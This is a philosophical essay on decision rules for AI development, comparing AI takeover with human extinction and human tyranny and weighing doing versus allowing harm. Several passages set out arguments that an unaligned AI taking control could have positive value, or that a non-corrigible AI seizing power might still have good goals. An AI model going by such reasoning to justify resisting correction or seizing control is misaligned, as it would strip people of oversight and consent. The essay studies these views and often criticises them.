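An AI civilisation might be worth something in itself. In a 2018 post, later analysed in *Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction is worth 0 and aligned AI is worth 100, the gamble is worth 90, so an AI could fall far short of being a good successor and still be better than extinction.

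Christiano guessed, with great uncertainty, that the AI's own flourishing would make up for a quarter of the value that humanity loses by building unaligned AI. He added that more thought could lower that estimate to zero or raise it above 90 per cent. An estimate of a quarter would put $t$ at about 25.

Some people expect to be happy for AI whatever it does, as parents are for their children. Christiano thinks it is just as accurate to compare AI to a company, such as an automated PepsiCo that spreads through the universe doing something like maximising profit. He also worries that developers will be able to make AI seem sympathetic whatever it is really like.

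*Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* makes the opposite complaint, that people dismiss unaligned AI because they picture a paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. Part of the evidence is a Twitter poll by the author, which at best shows where people's opinions come from, not what a misaligned AI would want.

Christiano's own case for unaligned successors starts from the golden rule and leads to a very strange plan. A civilisation would simulate the evolution of another one, test whether the simulated people are kind, and hand them its world if they are. "Kind" here means willing to do the same for others rather than risk extinction. If kind civilisations everywhere followed this plan, they would in effect swap worlds, and each would avoid the 10 per cent risk of extinction. He admits that the plan is implausible, and critics doubt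 that anyone could predict the behaviour of simulated aliens well enough to carry it out.

Under this argument, an unaligned AI that had passed a test of its kindness could be a good successor, but a system that escapes its makers' control has passed no such test. Christiano still strongly prefers aligned AI because it gives people more time to think before they do anything irreversible.

Shiller goes further and argues that humanity should arrange its own replacement. Most people agree that it would be wrong to make ourselves a little better off by making future generations much worse off, even if our choice also changes who those future people are. Shiller sees no good reason to accept this but deny that we should make future generations much better off when we would lose little by doing so. Human lives are far from the best possible. If artificial beings could live much better ones on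 the same resources, the generous thing would be to leave the resources to them.

One objection is that medicine could improve humans instead. Shiller replies that designing good lives from scratch will probably be easier than repairing a body and mind that didn't evolve for happiness. Artificial beings might also need much less land and energy.

Shiller's argument is a poor guide to takeover, though. He assumes that designers will be able to choose every morally relevant trait of the beings they create and leave out cruelty and other human vices, whereas the makers of a misaligned AI have failed to give it the goals they intended. He also rules out force, imagining that humanity dwindles in comfort over generations, accompanied by its artificial descendants. A takeover would kill or subdue people who never agreed to it. One can therefore accept his whole argument and still think that takeover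 is worse than extinction.

Successors might also matter to people alive today. Danaher argues in *Why we should create artificial offspring* that our lives could gain meaning from human-like lives that continue after we die. A paperclip maximiser would not provide this meaning because its existence would not be human-like.

### What depends on consciousness

If the AI feels nothing and creates nobody who does, its future contains no happiness or suffering, and many people would give it no value. But the AI's own consciousness only partly determines how good the future is. Christiano separates whether an AI can be well or badly off from whether it wants good things, and thinks the long-term future depends mostly on what it wants. For example, an AI that felt nothing could create billions of happy people if its goals included them, and a conscious AI could fill galaxies with unconscious machinery.

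A misaligned AI might create good experiences by accident while pursuing something else. Christiano doubts this would produce much value, because nobody would be trying to produce it. Someone who thinks the AI's own experiences could be intensely good has less reason to share that doubt.

Shiller argues briefly that artificial minds could be conscious. Engineers are getting better at copying what neurons do. If neural activity controls everything people do, then enough artificial neurons in the right arrangement would behave as a person does, and for similar reasons. People already attribute experiences to animals on those grounds. He doesn't claim this settles the matter, and he calls it "very reasonable" to think we could never know whether an artificial mind was conscious. The argument gives less support to the idea that an AI could be conscious if it doesn't work like a brain.

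The effect of this uncertainty depends on the decision rule. Suppose an AI's future would be worth 50 if the AI were conscious and 0 otherwise, and the chance of consciousness is 70 per cent. The expected value is 35, well above extinction. Under maximin, only the 30 per cent chance that it isn't conscious matters. As long as an unconscious AI with worthless goals might kill everyone, the worst takeover has no value, and $t$ can't be above 0.

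### Resources that others would have used

An AI that spreads through space might take what a later species or an alien civilisation would have used well. Let $q$ be the share of the reachable resources that others would have used if humanity had simply died out, $v$ the value of their use per unit, and $u$ the value of the AI's use per unit. After extinction from other causes, others use a share $q$ and the rest goes to waste, so each unit is worth $qv$ on average. After a takeover, the AI uses everything. Takeover is therefore better than extinction if

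$$u>qv.$$

To put this on the scale used for $t$, suppose that humanity with aligned AI would use all the resources at a value of 1 per unit. If extinction is 0 and prompt success is 100, then

$$t=100\,\frac{u-qv}{1-qv}.$$

The table below gives $t$ assuming others would use the resources just as well as humanity would ($v=1$). The values of $u$ are illustrative, and the calculation leaves out the people who die in the catastrophe.

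| Share others would have used, $q$ | Worthless AI, $u=0$ | $u=0.25$ | $u=0.7$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0 | 25 | 70 |
| 10% | −11 | 17 | 67 |
| 64% | −178 | −108 | 17 |
| 84% | −525 | −369 | −88 |

Christiano's guess corresponds to $u=0.25$, at which takeover is better than extinction only if others would have used less than a quarter of the resources. The figures in the bottom rows are low because extinction hardly reduces the value of the universe when others would use most of it nearly as well as humans would, while a worthless AI would destroy nearly all of that value.

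How well the others would use what they get matters as much as their share. If $q$ is 64 per cent but $v$ is only 0.3, the others would produce an average value of 0.19 per unit, and an AI with $u=0.25$ would do better. If they would create more misery than happiness, $v$ is negative, and even an AI that creates no value ($u=0$) would do better.

*Other Civilizations Would Claim 84+% of Our Cosmic Resources* estimates how much of what humanity could have claimed in space would go to other civilisations if humanity never left Earth. Its best guess is 84 per cent, and its conservative estimate is 64 per cent. Both figures come from models of how often civilisations arise and how they spread, and nobody has observed a civilisation other than our own.

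They also rely on an unusual assumption about how to make decisions. In a large enough universe, exact copies of us may face the same choice, and some decision theorists think we should choose as if for all of them. Up to a point, a universe with more civilisations contains more copies of us, so our choice has larger effects there, but neighbours in such a universe would also take whatever we left. If we ignore the copies, our choice matters most in a universe where humanity is alone and could claim everything. The same analysis finds that others would then mostly not replace us, so anyone who rejects the assumption about copies should use a much lower $q$.

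Riche, who made these estimates, also argues that other civilisations would be about as good as ours because humanity is probably typical. A critic objects that our own future could be much better or worse depending on what people do, and that choosing which version to attribute to aliens is arbitrary. Riche answers that this hardly matters while the versions differ by less than about 1 per cent, but might matter much more once people can predict the effects of their actions. This defence is weak here, because comparing success with takeover means assuming that our own future could vary enormously.

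If humanity died out, another intelligent species might evolve on Earth, which will probably remain habitable for another one to two billion years. The chance of this would depend on how humanity died. A pandemic that killed only humans would leave apes and other intelligent animals, while a nuclear war that ruined ecosystems would leave fewer of them. An AI that kept control of Earth could prevent another such species from evolving. Even if one did evolve, the delay would limit what it could do, because some resources in space would have decayed or moved out of reach.

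The resource argument works better for comparing averages than for comparing worst cases. The share $q$ averages over universes in which others would arrive and universes in which nobody would. Suppose the chooser treats these as separate states and values each outcome by how much good the universe ends up containing. The worst extinction is then one after which nobody else arrives, and it is worth 0. A worthless takeover is also worth 0, whether or not it kept others from using the resources. Because the two catastrophes tie, maximin no longer favours a Coordinated pause on this ground, and minimax regret again favours Build. To use the resource argument, the chooser has to say how likely it is that others would arrive.

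An exception is an AI that attacks others. If it reached an inhabited world and killed or enslaved the people there, someone could reasonably consider that worse than a universe where nobody ever lived.

### Views on which the two are equally bad

A pandemic that kills everyone and an AI that kills everyone may seem equally bad to someone who cares only about people now alive. They may also seem equally bad to someone who cares about humanity's long-term future and thinks only humans or their chosen heirs can carry it on, because both catastrophes end that future. Neither person needs a theory of machine consciousness or an estimate of $q$ to reach this view.

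If takeover and extinction from other causes were exactly equally bad, the tie under maximin would return, but even a small difference would break it. If a race leads to takeover in five years, and the disaster in state D would come 20 years into a pause, people now alive lose 15 more years of life in the takeover. Someone who counts only those people's lives should then think takeover slightly worse, and maximin would favour the pause. If the AI were sure to spare some people and let them live well, they would probably think takeover less bad than the disaster, and maximin would favour building.

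The claim that the two are roughly equally bad is easier to defend. It is enough for someone who uses expected value, since a small error in $t$ would seldom change their choice, but not for someone who uses maximin.

### Takeover by AI and takeover by people

A person or small group could also use AI to gain lasting control of the world. Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking this would be worse than takeover by AI itself, though he calls his paper, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, a rough research note.

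Davidson first compares how humans and AI systems acquire their values. Evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and everyday life often still does. Developers try to reward AI only for being helpful and honest, and they can watch a system in training much more closely than society can watch a person. He therefore expects AI to meet human moral standards better than the average human does.

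Only some humans and some AI systems would seize power, so the relevant comparison is between the values of those that would, not between the averages for all humans and all AI systems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the goodness of human values is spread evenly between 40 and 60 on some scale, and that of AI values between 20 and 90. The average is 50 for humans and 55 for AI. But if only those below 45 would seize power, the average among them is 42.5 for humans and 32.5 for AI. Because AI values are more uncertain, the worst of them may be much worse than the worst human values.

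Davidson raises this problem himself but argues that it is misleading. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on whether they respect other people's rights and control, and only partly on what they want in the long run. For an AI, the relevant trait is corrigibility, its willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Developers could fail to make an AI corrigible and still give it fairly good goals. A takeover would therefore show that the AI wasn't corrigible, but it would be only moderate evidence that its goals were bad.

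Humans who seize power are likely to be unusually self-obsessed and ruthless, and some may be sadistic or vengeful. Some might behave better after the takeover, because a secure ruler has less reason to harm people. Davidson also expects that an AI able to take over would make fewer disastrous mistakes than a human ruler, though a human who followed AI advice could avoid them too.

The weakest part of his case is his inference from present AI to future AI. He points out that developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks, such as writing software, and reward them for getting things done. That could produce an AI that likes making progress and keeping code tidy, and would use the future for something mostly worthless to humans. He still expects such an AI to have picked up some concern for people and to create a lot of value. But a misaligned AI is by definition one whose training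 didn't work as intended, so what developers try to reward is poor evidence of what it would want.

*Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* was also posted on LessWrong, an online forum, where a commenter recalled that several people on the forum had discussed the question before and reached the opposite conclusion, that human takeover would probably be better on average.

Davidson compares AI takeover with human rule, so his argument bears on extinction only indirectly. If he is right, and permanent rule by a few people would be better than extinction on average, then so would AI takeover. This wouldn't satisfy a follower of maximin, because Davidson accepts that an AI might waste most of the future.

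### A rival's AI and a rival's rule

People who want to win an AI race often fear that a rival government would rule the world permanently. That outcome assumes that alignment has succeeded and the rival's AI does what its government wants. If a misaligned AI took over instead, the rival government would lose control along with everyone else. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Davidson discussed how AI could help tiny groups seize power. A ruler whose soldiers and officials are obedient machines needs less cooperation from other people.

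The table doesn't include permanent rule by a rival, because the careless rivals in state C build misaligned AI. Including it requires another state, in which whoever builds advanced AI succeeds and the rival would use it to rule permanently. In that state, Build is worth 100 and a Coordinated pause 90. The value of a Unilateral pause is the value of the rival's rule, which could be anything from terrible to very good. It might be good because a ruler with the wealth of many galaxies would soon have every comfort he could use, and even a faint wish to do good might then decide what happened to the rest. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies to this argument that he might prefer to use the rest to live as long as possible, or to build endless temples to his god.

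Adding this state matters under maximin only if the rival's rule would be worse than both extinction and takeover, because Unilateral pause can already end in either. It matters much more under expected value. If the rival's rule would be worth 60, losing the race to a competent tyranny is far less bad than losing it to a careless developer, and the case for racing is weaker. The chooser's own leaders might also use aligned AI to rule permanently as tyrants, in which case the 100 for Build is too high.

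## Causing a catastrophe, allowing one, and leaving one to a rival

Maximin compares outcomes and ignores who brings them about. If two AI takeovers leave the world in the same condition, the rule ranks them equally, even if the chooser built one AI and a rival built the other. Many people care who causes a catastrophe, and would refuse to build the AI that ended humanity even if somebody else might build it instead. If they are right, this difference could break the tie between Build and the two pauses.

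### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that killing someone is harder to justify than failing to save them. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, retell a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to save five people from the incoming tide, but someone is walking on the only quick path and can't get out of the way in time. Most people think the driver must let the five drown rather than run over the one.

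Foot explains this by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. People do harm if they start the sequence or keep it going when it would otherwise have stopped. They allow harm if they remove an obstacle to the sequence or fail to step in. Driving on would start the sequence that kills the walker, whereas the tide was already coming in.

Warren Quinn draws the line differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. He asks whether a person's most direct contribution to the harm is an action or a failure to act, and he sometimes counts an object's action as the person's own. Suppose a train passenger could stop the train before it hits someone tied to the track, but lets it run in order to reach their destination. Quinn thinks this purpose makes the train's action the passenger's own, so the passenger kills that person.

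Fiona Woollard's account of the difference between doing and allowing harm depends partly on what belongs to whom. Someone who takes away a safety net that belongs to the person falling does harm, while someone who declines to lend their own net allows it. She argues that our bodies and belongings are only really ours if other people aren't allowed to damage them and we aren't always required to give them up to help others.

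The catastrophes in the table fit these accounts as follows.

| Option and states | The chooser's connection to the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Build, A and B | Starts the sequence that ends in takeover |
| Unilateral pause, B and C | Fails to stop a rival from starting it |
| Unilateral pause, D | Fails to build the AI that would have prevented another disaster |
| Coordinated pause, D | Fails to build that AI, and helps to stop others from building it |

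A builder may be responsible for an AI takeover even if the AI itself decides to take over. MacAskill and Mogensen discuss a case by Frances Kamm that supports this, in which a town considers buying an ambulance whose on-board AI will run over a pedestrian when that is the only way to save a larger number of patients. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would be wrong for the town to use it, even though no human driver would make the decision to run someone over. If they are right, people can be responsible for harm that a machine they put into service chooses to do.

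The Coordinated pause is harder to classify because an agreement also stops other people from building. On Jeff McMahan's account, someone who withdraws protection merely allows the resulting harm only if they provided the protection themselves and it either isn't working yet or needs more from them. A developer that shelves its own project meets these conditions. But a government that shuts down someone else's project didn't provide the protection, so if that project would have prevented the disaster in D, the government comes close to causing it.

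### Harm that runs through someone else's choice

In B and C, a Unilateral pause ends in catastrophe only because a rival decides to build. The law often treats such a decision as a reason to hold other people less responsible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts first ask whether a person's conduct contributed to the harm, then apply several limits on responsibility. One limit is the new intervening act. H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that the chain of causation can be broken by what Oxford Royale's *Causation and Responsibility in Criminal Law* calls a third party's "free, voluntary and informed act". For example, if a shop sells a kitchen knife and the customer later murders someone with it, the murderer is to blame.

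Everyday morality follows a similar rule, partly because people would have little freedom if they had to answer for everything others might do in response. But another person's choice doesn't always reduce one's own responsibility. Hitler and Stalin, for example, killed millions through subordinates. Foot says that having someone killed isn't strictly killing them but "seems just the same morally speaking".

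It also matters whether a person knowingly supplies the means of harm. MacAskill and Mogensen describe an arms trader who can sell weapons to a dictator, knowing they will be used to murder civilians. If the trader refuses, a competitor will make the sale. They think the trader should still refuse, and that this makes sense only if one can do harm through another person's free act. A duty to prevent harm can also make someone partly responsible for what another person does, as when a babysitter leaves the front door open and a burglar gets in.

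A developer that stops alone, and has given its rivals nothing, therefore has a weak connection to a takeover by a rival's AI. It only failed to prevent the takeover, and someone else chose to take the risk. The connection is stronger if the rival used the developer's published methods or a copy of its model. A careless rival may also not realise that its AI is misaligned. Its act then isn't fully informed, so those who gave it the means can't rely on Hart and Honoré's rule.

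A leading developer that pauses may already have helped to start the race. The philosopher Jason Hanna discusses someone who poisoned a teapot in the morning and can still warn the victim in the afternoon. If the poisoner can either give the warning or save five strangers from drowning, it seems they must give the warning, although a bystander with the same choice should save the five. Because the poisoner created the danger, they have a stronger duty than others to prevent the harm. By the same reasoning, a developer that helped its rivals to catch up may have a duty to do more than pause, for example by giving the world free access to its safety research.

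### George and his keener colleague

In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, a chemist who badly needs work to support his family. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such research, but the colleague tells him that if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. Someone who looks only at the results should tell George to accept. Williams thought this conclusion was too hasty, because each person is specially responsible for their own actions, and George would have to act against convictions central to his life.

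Anthropic's case for staying in the race, that less careful developers would set the pace if it stopped, resembles the colleague's advice. Its case is better in one respect, because George could only slow the weapons research down, whereas a careful builder in state C succeeds and prevents a takeover. But if a developer has misjudged how careful it is, its AI could kill everyone, while if George has misjudged his influence, the laboratory only gains a reluctant chemist.

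Refusing can also affect what other people do. Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, argues that acts of moral independence "help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such an effect would raise the probability of state A in the table, where rivals would hold back if the chooser did, but maximin gives this benefit no weight.

Glover admits that "if I don't do it, someone else will" is very hard to fault if only consequences count. He distinguishes it from the claim that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He tests that claim with an example that Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021) also covers. A hundred bandits each take one bean from every villager's bowl of a hundred beans, instead of each stealing one whole bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager, yet all the villagers go hungry. Glover concludes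 that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm, however small.

Developers who each speed up the race a little are like these bandits, and none of them can claim its share is zero. George's position is different, because his refusal doesn't reduce the total if someone replaces him. Even then, "it will happen anyway" may be a weaker argument than it seems. *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice* (2023) points out that one person's actions can make a problem better or worse even if it will persist whatever they do. For example, a pause that fails to prevent a rival's AI might delay it.

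Glover also considers what would happen if people generally accepted such excuses, and the class notes describe the danger that people would use them to justify terrible behaviour. A company that hopes to earn a fortune from AI has a motive to believe that its rivals are more reckless than it is.

### Agency as part of how bad an outcome is

One way to account for agency is to include it in the value of an outcome. MacAskill and Mogensen use a method from the philosopher Seth Lazar that ranks outcomes by everything that matters morally, including who did what. On that ranking, running over a walker to save five people from drowning ranks below letting them drown.

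Maximin can use such a ranking. Suppose the chooser subtracts $a$ from the value of any takeover they cause, and let $t$ again be the value of takeover apart from this. The worst case is then $t-a$ for Build, the lower of $t$ and 0 for a Unilateral pause, and 0 for a Coordinated pause. A Unilateral pause beats Build when

$$a>\max(t,0).$$

If takeover and extinction from other causes are equally bad, any positive $a$ is enough for pausing to win, because both pauses have a worst case of 0 and Build has a lower one. If $t$ is 20, pausing wins only if the chooser's dislike of causing a takeover is greater than 20 points.

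If every developer reasoned this way with a large enough $a$, they would all stop building. But the AI the chooser builds after a pause might be misaligned too. Once that possibility is included, every option can end in $t-a$, and they all tie again when $t \le 0$.

It is also unclear what $a$ measures. A person killed by the chooser's AI loses exactly as much as one killed by a rival's, so the deduction doesn't reflect a difference in harm to the victims. If it stands for the chooser's guilt or clean record, it is tiny compared with the loss of humanity, yet under maximin it could still settle the choice. The philosopher Ingmar Persson finds "repulsive moral self-indulgence" in giving special weight to one's own violations of people's rights.

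### Agency as a limit on what one may do

Quinn has a better account of the distinction, on which doing harm is much harder to justify than allowing it but doesn't make the outcome worse. For example, the police may enter a home without permission in some circumstances where an ordinary citizen may not, so the right against the police is easier to override. Yet an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a citizen. Similarly, a chooser can accept that the two takeovers are equally bad and still think it harder to justify risking one with their own AI.

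Hanna's poisoner shows why a limit of this kind differs from a deduction. Suppose five people are about to drink the poison, and an unconscious stranger is blocking the only road to them. If the poisoner's only duty were to cause as few deaths as possible, they should drive over the stranger, because they would then kill one person instead of five. Most people think the poisoner may not do this. Helping to create a danger therefore doesn't permit a developer to do further harm to remove it.

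Maximin can't represent this. Giving Build an extremely low value in every state, even in C and D where it succeeds, would reflect the view that gambling with everyone's lives is wrong however it turns out. But the limit itself would then rule out Build, leaving maximin no role in the choice between Build and a pause.

If a company can't get an agreement, maximin ranks Build and a Unilateral pause equally, while leximin and minimax regret favour Build. But if the company may not risk causing a takeover, only the Unilateral pause is allowed, even if a rival is likely to build dangerous AI as a result.

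How plausible this is depends on how strict the limit is. Suppose the probabilities are 5 per cent for A, 20 per cent for B, 65 per cent for C and 10 per cent for D. Build then has a 25 per cent chance of catastrophe and Unilateral pause has a 95 per cent chance. An absolute limit still requires the company to stop. If the limit only gives catastrophes the company causes more weight than those it allows, the company should stop when that weight is more than $95/25$, or 3.8, times as great. If causing a catastrophe is only twice as hard to justify as allowing one, the company should build.

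In state B, everyone dies whether the company builds or stops alone. Frances Howard-Snyder's example of Franz, an SS officer, suggests that B should still count in the calculation. Franz tortures a prisoner to death, and if he had stayed at home, his friend Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz still killed the prisoner, and having a replacement makes his act no less wrong. The comparison isn't exact, because Franz means to kill, while a builder hopes that nobody will die.

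### Whether governments may allow harm

A private person may usually put their own life and projects ahead of preventing harm elsewhere. In a 2005 paper on capital punishment, the legal scholars Cass Sunstein and Adrian Vermeule argued that governments can't rely on the same distinction between causing harm and allowing it. A government always has some policy about what to permit, forbid and prevent, so leaving people unprotected is also a choice. By their reasoning, if executions deterred many murders, a state that refused to carry them out would be responsible for the murders they would have prevented.

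This makes both pauses harder for a government to defend than for a company. Protecting people from pandemics is part of a government's job, so it can't treat the disaster in D as merely something it allowed. It also can't treat a race between its own companies as something it has no part in, because it could regulate them.

Governments still seem to face limits on what they may do. In another of Foot's cases, a judge can frame an innocent man and have him executed to prevent a riot that will kill five people. Foot thought this would be wrong, and the judge is acting for the state. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument gives governments a persuasive reason to accept more responsibility for the harm they allow, but it doesn't show that they may cause harm whenever doing so would reduce the total.

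### Whether the preference for inaction is a mistake

Some psychologists think people often misapply the distinction. Ritov and Baron (1990), in *Reluctance to vaccinate*, asked 53 students about a disease that kills 10 in every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent it completely but kill some children through side effects. The students gave the highest death rate from side effects that they thought a government should accept in a compulsory programme.

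Any vaccine death rate below 10 would save lives overall. But 23 per cent of respondents would accept no deaths from the vaccine, 57 per cent gave a limit between 1 and 8, and only 9 per cent gave 9 or 10. The rest gave no usable answer. When the vaccine killed only children who would have died of the disease anyway, 47 per cent accepted the highest rate offered.

The children in that version resemble the people in state B, who die whether a company acting alone builds or pauses. Many of the students evidently thought that causing a death matters less if the victim would have died anyway, although Franz's case suggests the opposite. But the vaccine was meant to save lives, so it is closer to what a well-meaning developer does.

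In another experiment, the average acceptable death rate was about 5.5 in 10,000 for a parent deciding about their own child and 5.8 for supporting a law, a difference that could be due to chance. The students also became less willing to vaccinate when they learned that some unidentifiable children were at special risk from the vaccine, although the overall risk was the same. Learning the same thing about the disease had no clear effect. People may similarly worry more about missing information on a new AI than about missing information on the dangers of a pause.

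These were small groups of students making imaginary choices. Ritov and Baron themselves write that most of their subjects showed no bias, and that people in positions of responsibility can be biased towards acting. In *Omission bias in vaccination decisions*, Connolly and Reb dispute whether such studies show an omission bias.

Ritov and Baron also offer an argument that doesn't depend on their results. Suppose someone must either kill five people or let ten die, all chosen at random from the same population. Each member is twice as likely to die if the ten are left to die, so each would want the five killed instead. Kamm's ambulance case is a counterexample for those who share the intuition about it, because what the ambulance does could improve everyone's chances and still seem wrong.

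The argument is stronger for extinction than for the ambulance. The pedestrian dies so that others can live, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill everyone, including the people the developer took the risk to benefit. Quinn bases the limit on each person's right to a say over their own body. If building were safer for everyone and everyone agreed to it, that right would give no reason to object.

Nobody has agreed to take the risk of building advanced AI. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares the head of an AI company to a taxi driver who wants to jump a drawbridge as it opens, except that the driver asks the passengers first. He accepts that giving every person a veto would stop all large projects, and wants well-informed voters to decide about the risk in elections.

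### When every act has vast effects

MacAskill and Mogensen raise a problem for the view that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it. A drive to the supermarket slightly delays other people, which can change when a couple conceives and therefore which child they have. That child will affect others, and over the centuries the drive will cause many deaths, for example in car accidents, and prevent many others. On this view, if preventing deaths doesn't make up for causing them, the driver should have stayed at home. People should then do as little as possible, which is absurd.

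One reply is that other people's free choices break the causal connection between an act and later harm. Most of the harm would then no longer count, but the arms trader would be innocent too. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* suggests using a narrower idea of causing, on which a mother's schoolteacher didn't cause her child's birth. According to the encyclopedia, the reply in *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (Unruh, 2023) depends on whether an act increases anyone's risk as judged in advance. A drive to the shops gives no particular person a reason to expect harm, while launching an AI that may be misaligned puts everyone at risk in a way its makers can foresee.

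If either reply works, the distinction between causing and allowing harm survives and still counts against Build. If neither does, the distinction also counts against pausing, because negotiating a treaty and inspecting data centres would change who is born too. MacAskill and Mogensen suggest avoiding the problem by devoting one's life to improving the long-term future, but that doesn't settle whether to build or pause, since people on both sides believe they are doing that.

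Even a limit on foreseeable risks can't forbid every one, because, as Häggström notes, crossing a street has some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. The limit needs a threshold probability below which a risk is allowed, and MacAskill and Mogensen show that this threshold can't be the same for every act. If a chance of killing one person is just small enough to ignore, the same chance of killing a million people is too large to ignore. The threshold for a risk of killing everyone should therefore be far lower than the threshold for the risks people take when they drive.

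The computer scientist Scott Aaronson sets his threshold for continuing AI development at a 2 per cent chance of extinction. Häggström warns against applying this threshold to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. A threshold would have to cover the combined risk from all developers, and a company that adopts one alone controls only its own part of that risk.

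## Whether giving the worst case absolute priority is coherent

A threshold lets people accept small risks of catastrophe, but under absolute priority, any gain in avoiding catastrophe, however small, outweighs every other gain. Two rules fit that description, and people often confuse them. Maximin compares only the worst outcomes and ignores how likely they are. The other rule picks the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe and considers everything else only to break ties. Bostrom's maxipok works much like the second rule when people follow it strictly, though he intended it as a rule of thumb.

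"Coherent" also has more than one meaning. A rule is incoherent if it both requires and forbids the same choice. Critics also call a rule incoherent if it breaks a condition they think every reasonable rule should meet, and the strength of that criticism depends on how well the condition is justified.

### Maximin and the job in Chicago

Suppose we add to the AI table an option worth 0.001 in every state, a future barely better than extinction. Every other option has a worst case of 0, so maximin ranks the new one first. Compared with a Coordinated pause, the new option gives up almost 90 points in states A, B and C to gain 0.001 in D. Maximin would still rank it first if late success were worth a million.

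The economist John Harsanyi gives an everyday example in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (Harsanyi, 1975). A New Yorker has two job offers, a dull and badly paid one in New York and an excellent one in Chicago. The Chicago job starts the next day, so taking it means flying, and the plane might crash. Because the worst outcome of flying is death and the worst outcome of staying is a poor job, maximin requires the New York job, however safe the plane and however good the work in Chicago. Harsanyi calls this highly irrational, and adds that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

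He assumes that the New Yorker has no chance of dying in any other way. If a taxi might kill them in New York, staying and flying have the same worst case, as the bus and the walk did, and maximin no longer forbids the flight.

Harsanyi was criticising Rawls, who had used maximin to work out principles of justice. Rawls had warned that a counterexample may show only that a theory is wrong somewhere, as every theory probably is. Harsanyi replied that these counterexamples count against the theory's most basic principle. He accepted that following maximin is sometimes sensible, but only when maximising expected value would lead to much the same choice. Gardiner's choice between a possible bullet and a possible slap is such a case, since risking the slap has the better expected value on almost any estimate of the odds.

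### Continuity

Harsanyi thinks maximin goes wrong because it violates continuity. His continuity condition concerns small probabilities, whereas Milnor's axiom of the same name, which maximin satisfies, concerns small changes in the value of outcomes. The philosopher Orri Stefánsson explains in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* that, under Harsanyi's condition, no outcome is so bad that people should refuse to risk it however high the chance of getting something better than they have now.

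Suppose the chooser can have late success for certain, worth 90, or take a gamble. The gamble ends in catastrophe, worth 0, with probability $p$, and otherwise brings prompt success, worth 100. Expected value favours the gamble when

$$(1-p)\cdot100>90,$$

that is, when $p$ is below 10 per cent. Continuity doesn't require that figure. It requires only that the gamble be acceptable at some probability above zero, perhaps one in a billion. Under absolute priority no such probability exists, because the certain option always carries less risk. Maximin rules out the gamble too, since its worst case is 0.

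A defender of absolute priority could answer that losing humanity differs from losing one traveller because nobody would be left to recover. That is a good reason to give extinction enormous weight, but any finite weight, however large, is compatible with continuity.

But a rule can violate continuity without contradicting itself. The philosophers Paul Bartha, Daniel Steel and DesRoches developed a precise version of the rule about likelihood. Each outcome gets a catastrophe score, −1 for a catastrophe and 0 for anything else, and a separate score for ordinary costs and benefits. The chooser compares the average catastrophe scores, which are the probabilities of catastrophe with a minus sign, and looks at the ordinary scores only if those averages are equal. Such rules are called lexical because dictionaries order words in the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters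 match. The rule ranks all the options without cycles, and according to Stefánsson, it satisfies every standard axiom of expected utility theory except continuity.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the rule mainly as an accurate description of how people reason when they take precautions in real cases. They add that it is a practical tool when probabilities and values are too vague for ordinary calculation. Stefánsson finds it very hard to believe that the rule captures what really matters, but accepts that people might sometimes do better by using it than by attempting the full calculation.

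### When one remote possibility decides

A single very unlikely state can reverse which option maximin favours. Suppose takeover is worth 20 and state D is not on the list. The worst case is 90 for a Coordinated pause and 20 for Build, so maximin favours the pause. If D is added with a probability of one in a million, the worst case for the pause drops to 0 and maximin favours Build.

The lexical rule is more stable, because adding D raises the pause's chance of catastrophe by only one in a million, which changes the choice only if the two options' chances were already that close. But they are that close whenever neither option seemed to carry any risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson imagines a government deciding whether to lock down the economy during an epidemic. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown at most $x-1$ extra patients will need intensive care, and the government thinks the economic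 gain justifies this. Then a fringe expert with little credibility predicts $x$ patients, the number the government has defined as catastrophic. Because he might be right, no economic gain can now justify staying open under the lexical rule.

A sharp cut-off is a problem because one extra patient then outweighs any amount of money. If the government instead leaves the cut-off vague and never treats one more patient as decisive, it can accept a long series of small steps that ends in an obvious catastrophe. The rule ranks that catastrophe below the starting point, so the choices form a cycle. Stefánsson argues that the only other alternative is paralysis, in which the rule permits neither a lockdown nor staying open.

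He grants that extinction may be different, because humanity either dies out or survives. But existential catastrophe is a wider category. If the line is drawn at losing half of humanity's potential value, a future that keeps 49 per cent is a catastrophe and one that keeps 51 per cent is not. Absolute priority would make that two-point gap matter more than any gap between two futures on the same side of the line.

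### Peterson's theorems

The best-known charge of incoherence is against likelihood rules, not maximin. Peterson (2006) argues in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that no version of the principle can reasonably guide decisions that may lead to fatal outcomes, and proves two theorems in support. "Fatal" means any outcome bad enough to call for precaution. The chooser doesn't need exact probabilities, only judgements that one outcome is more likely than another.

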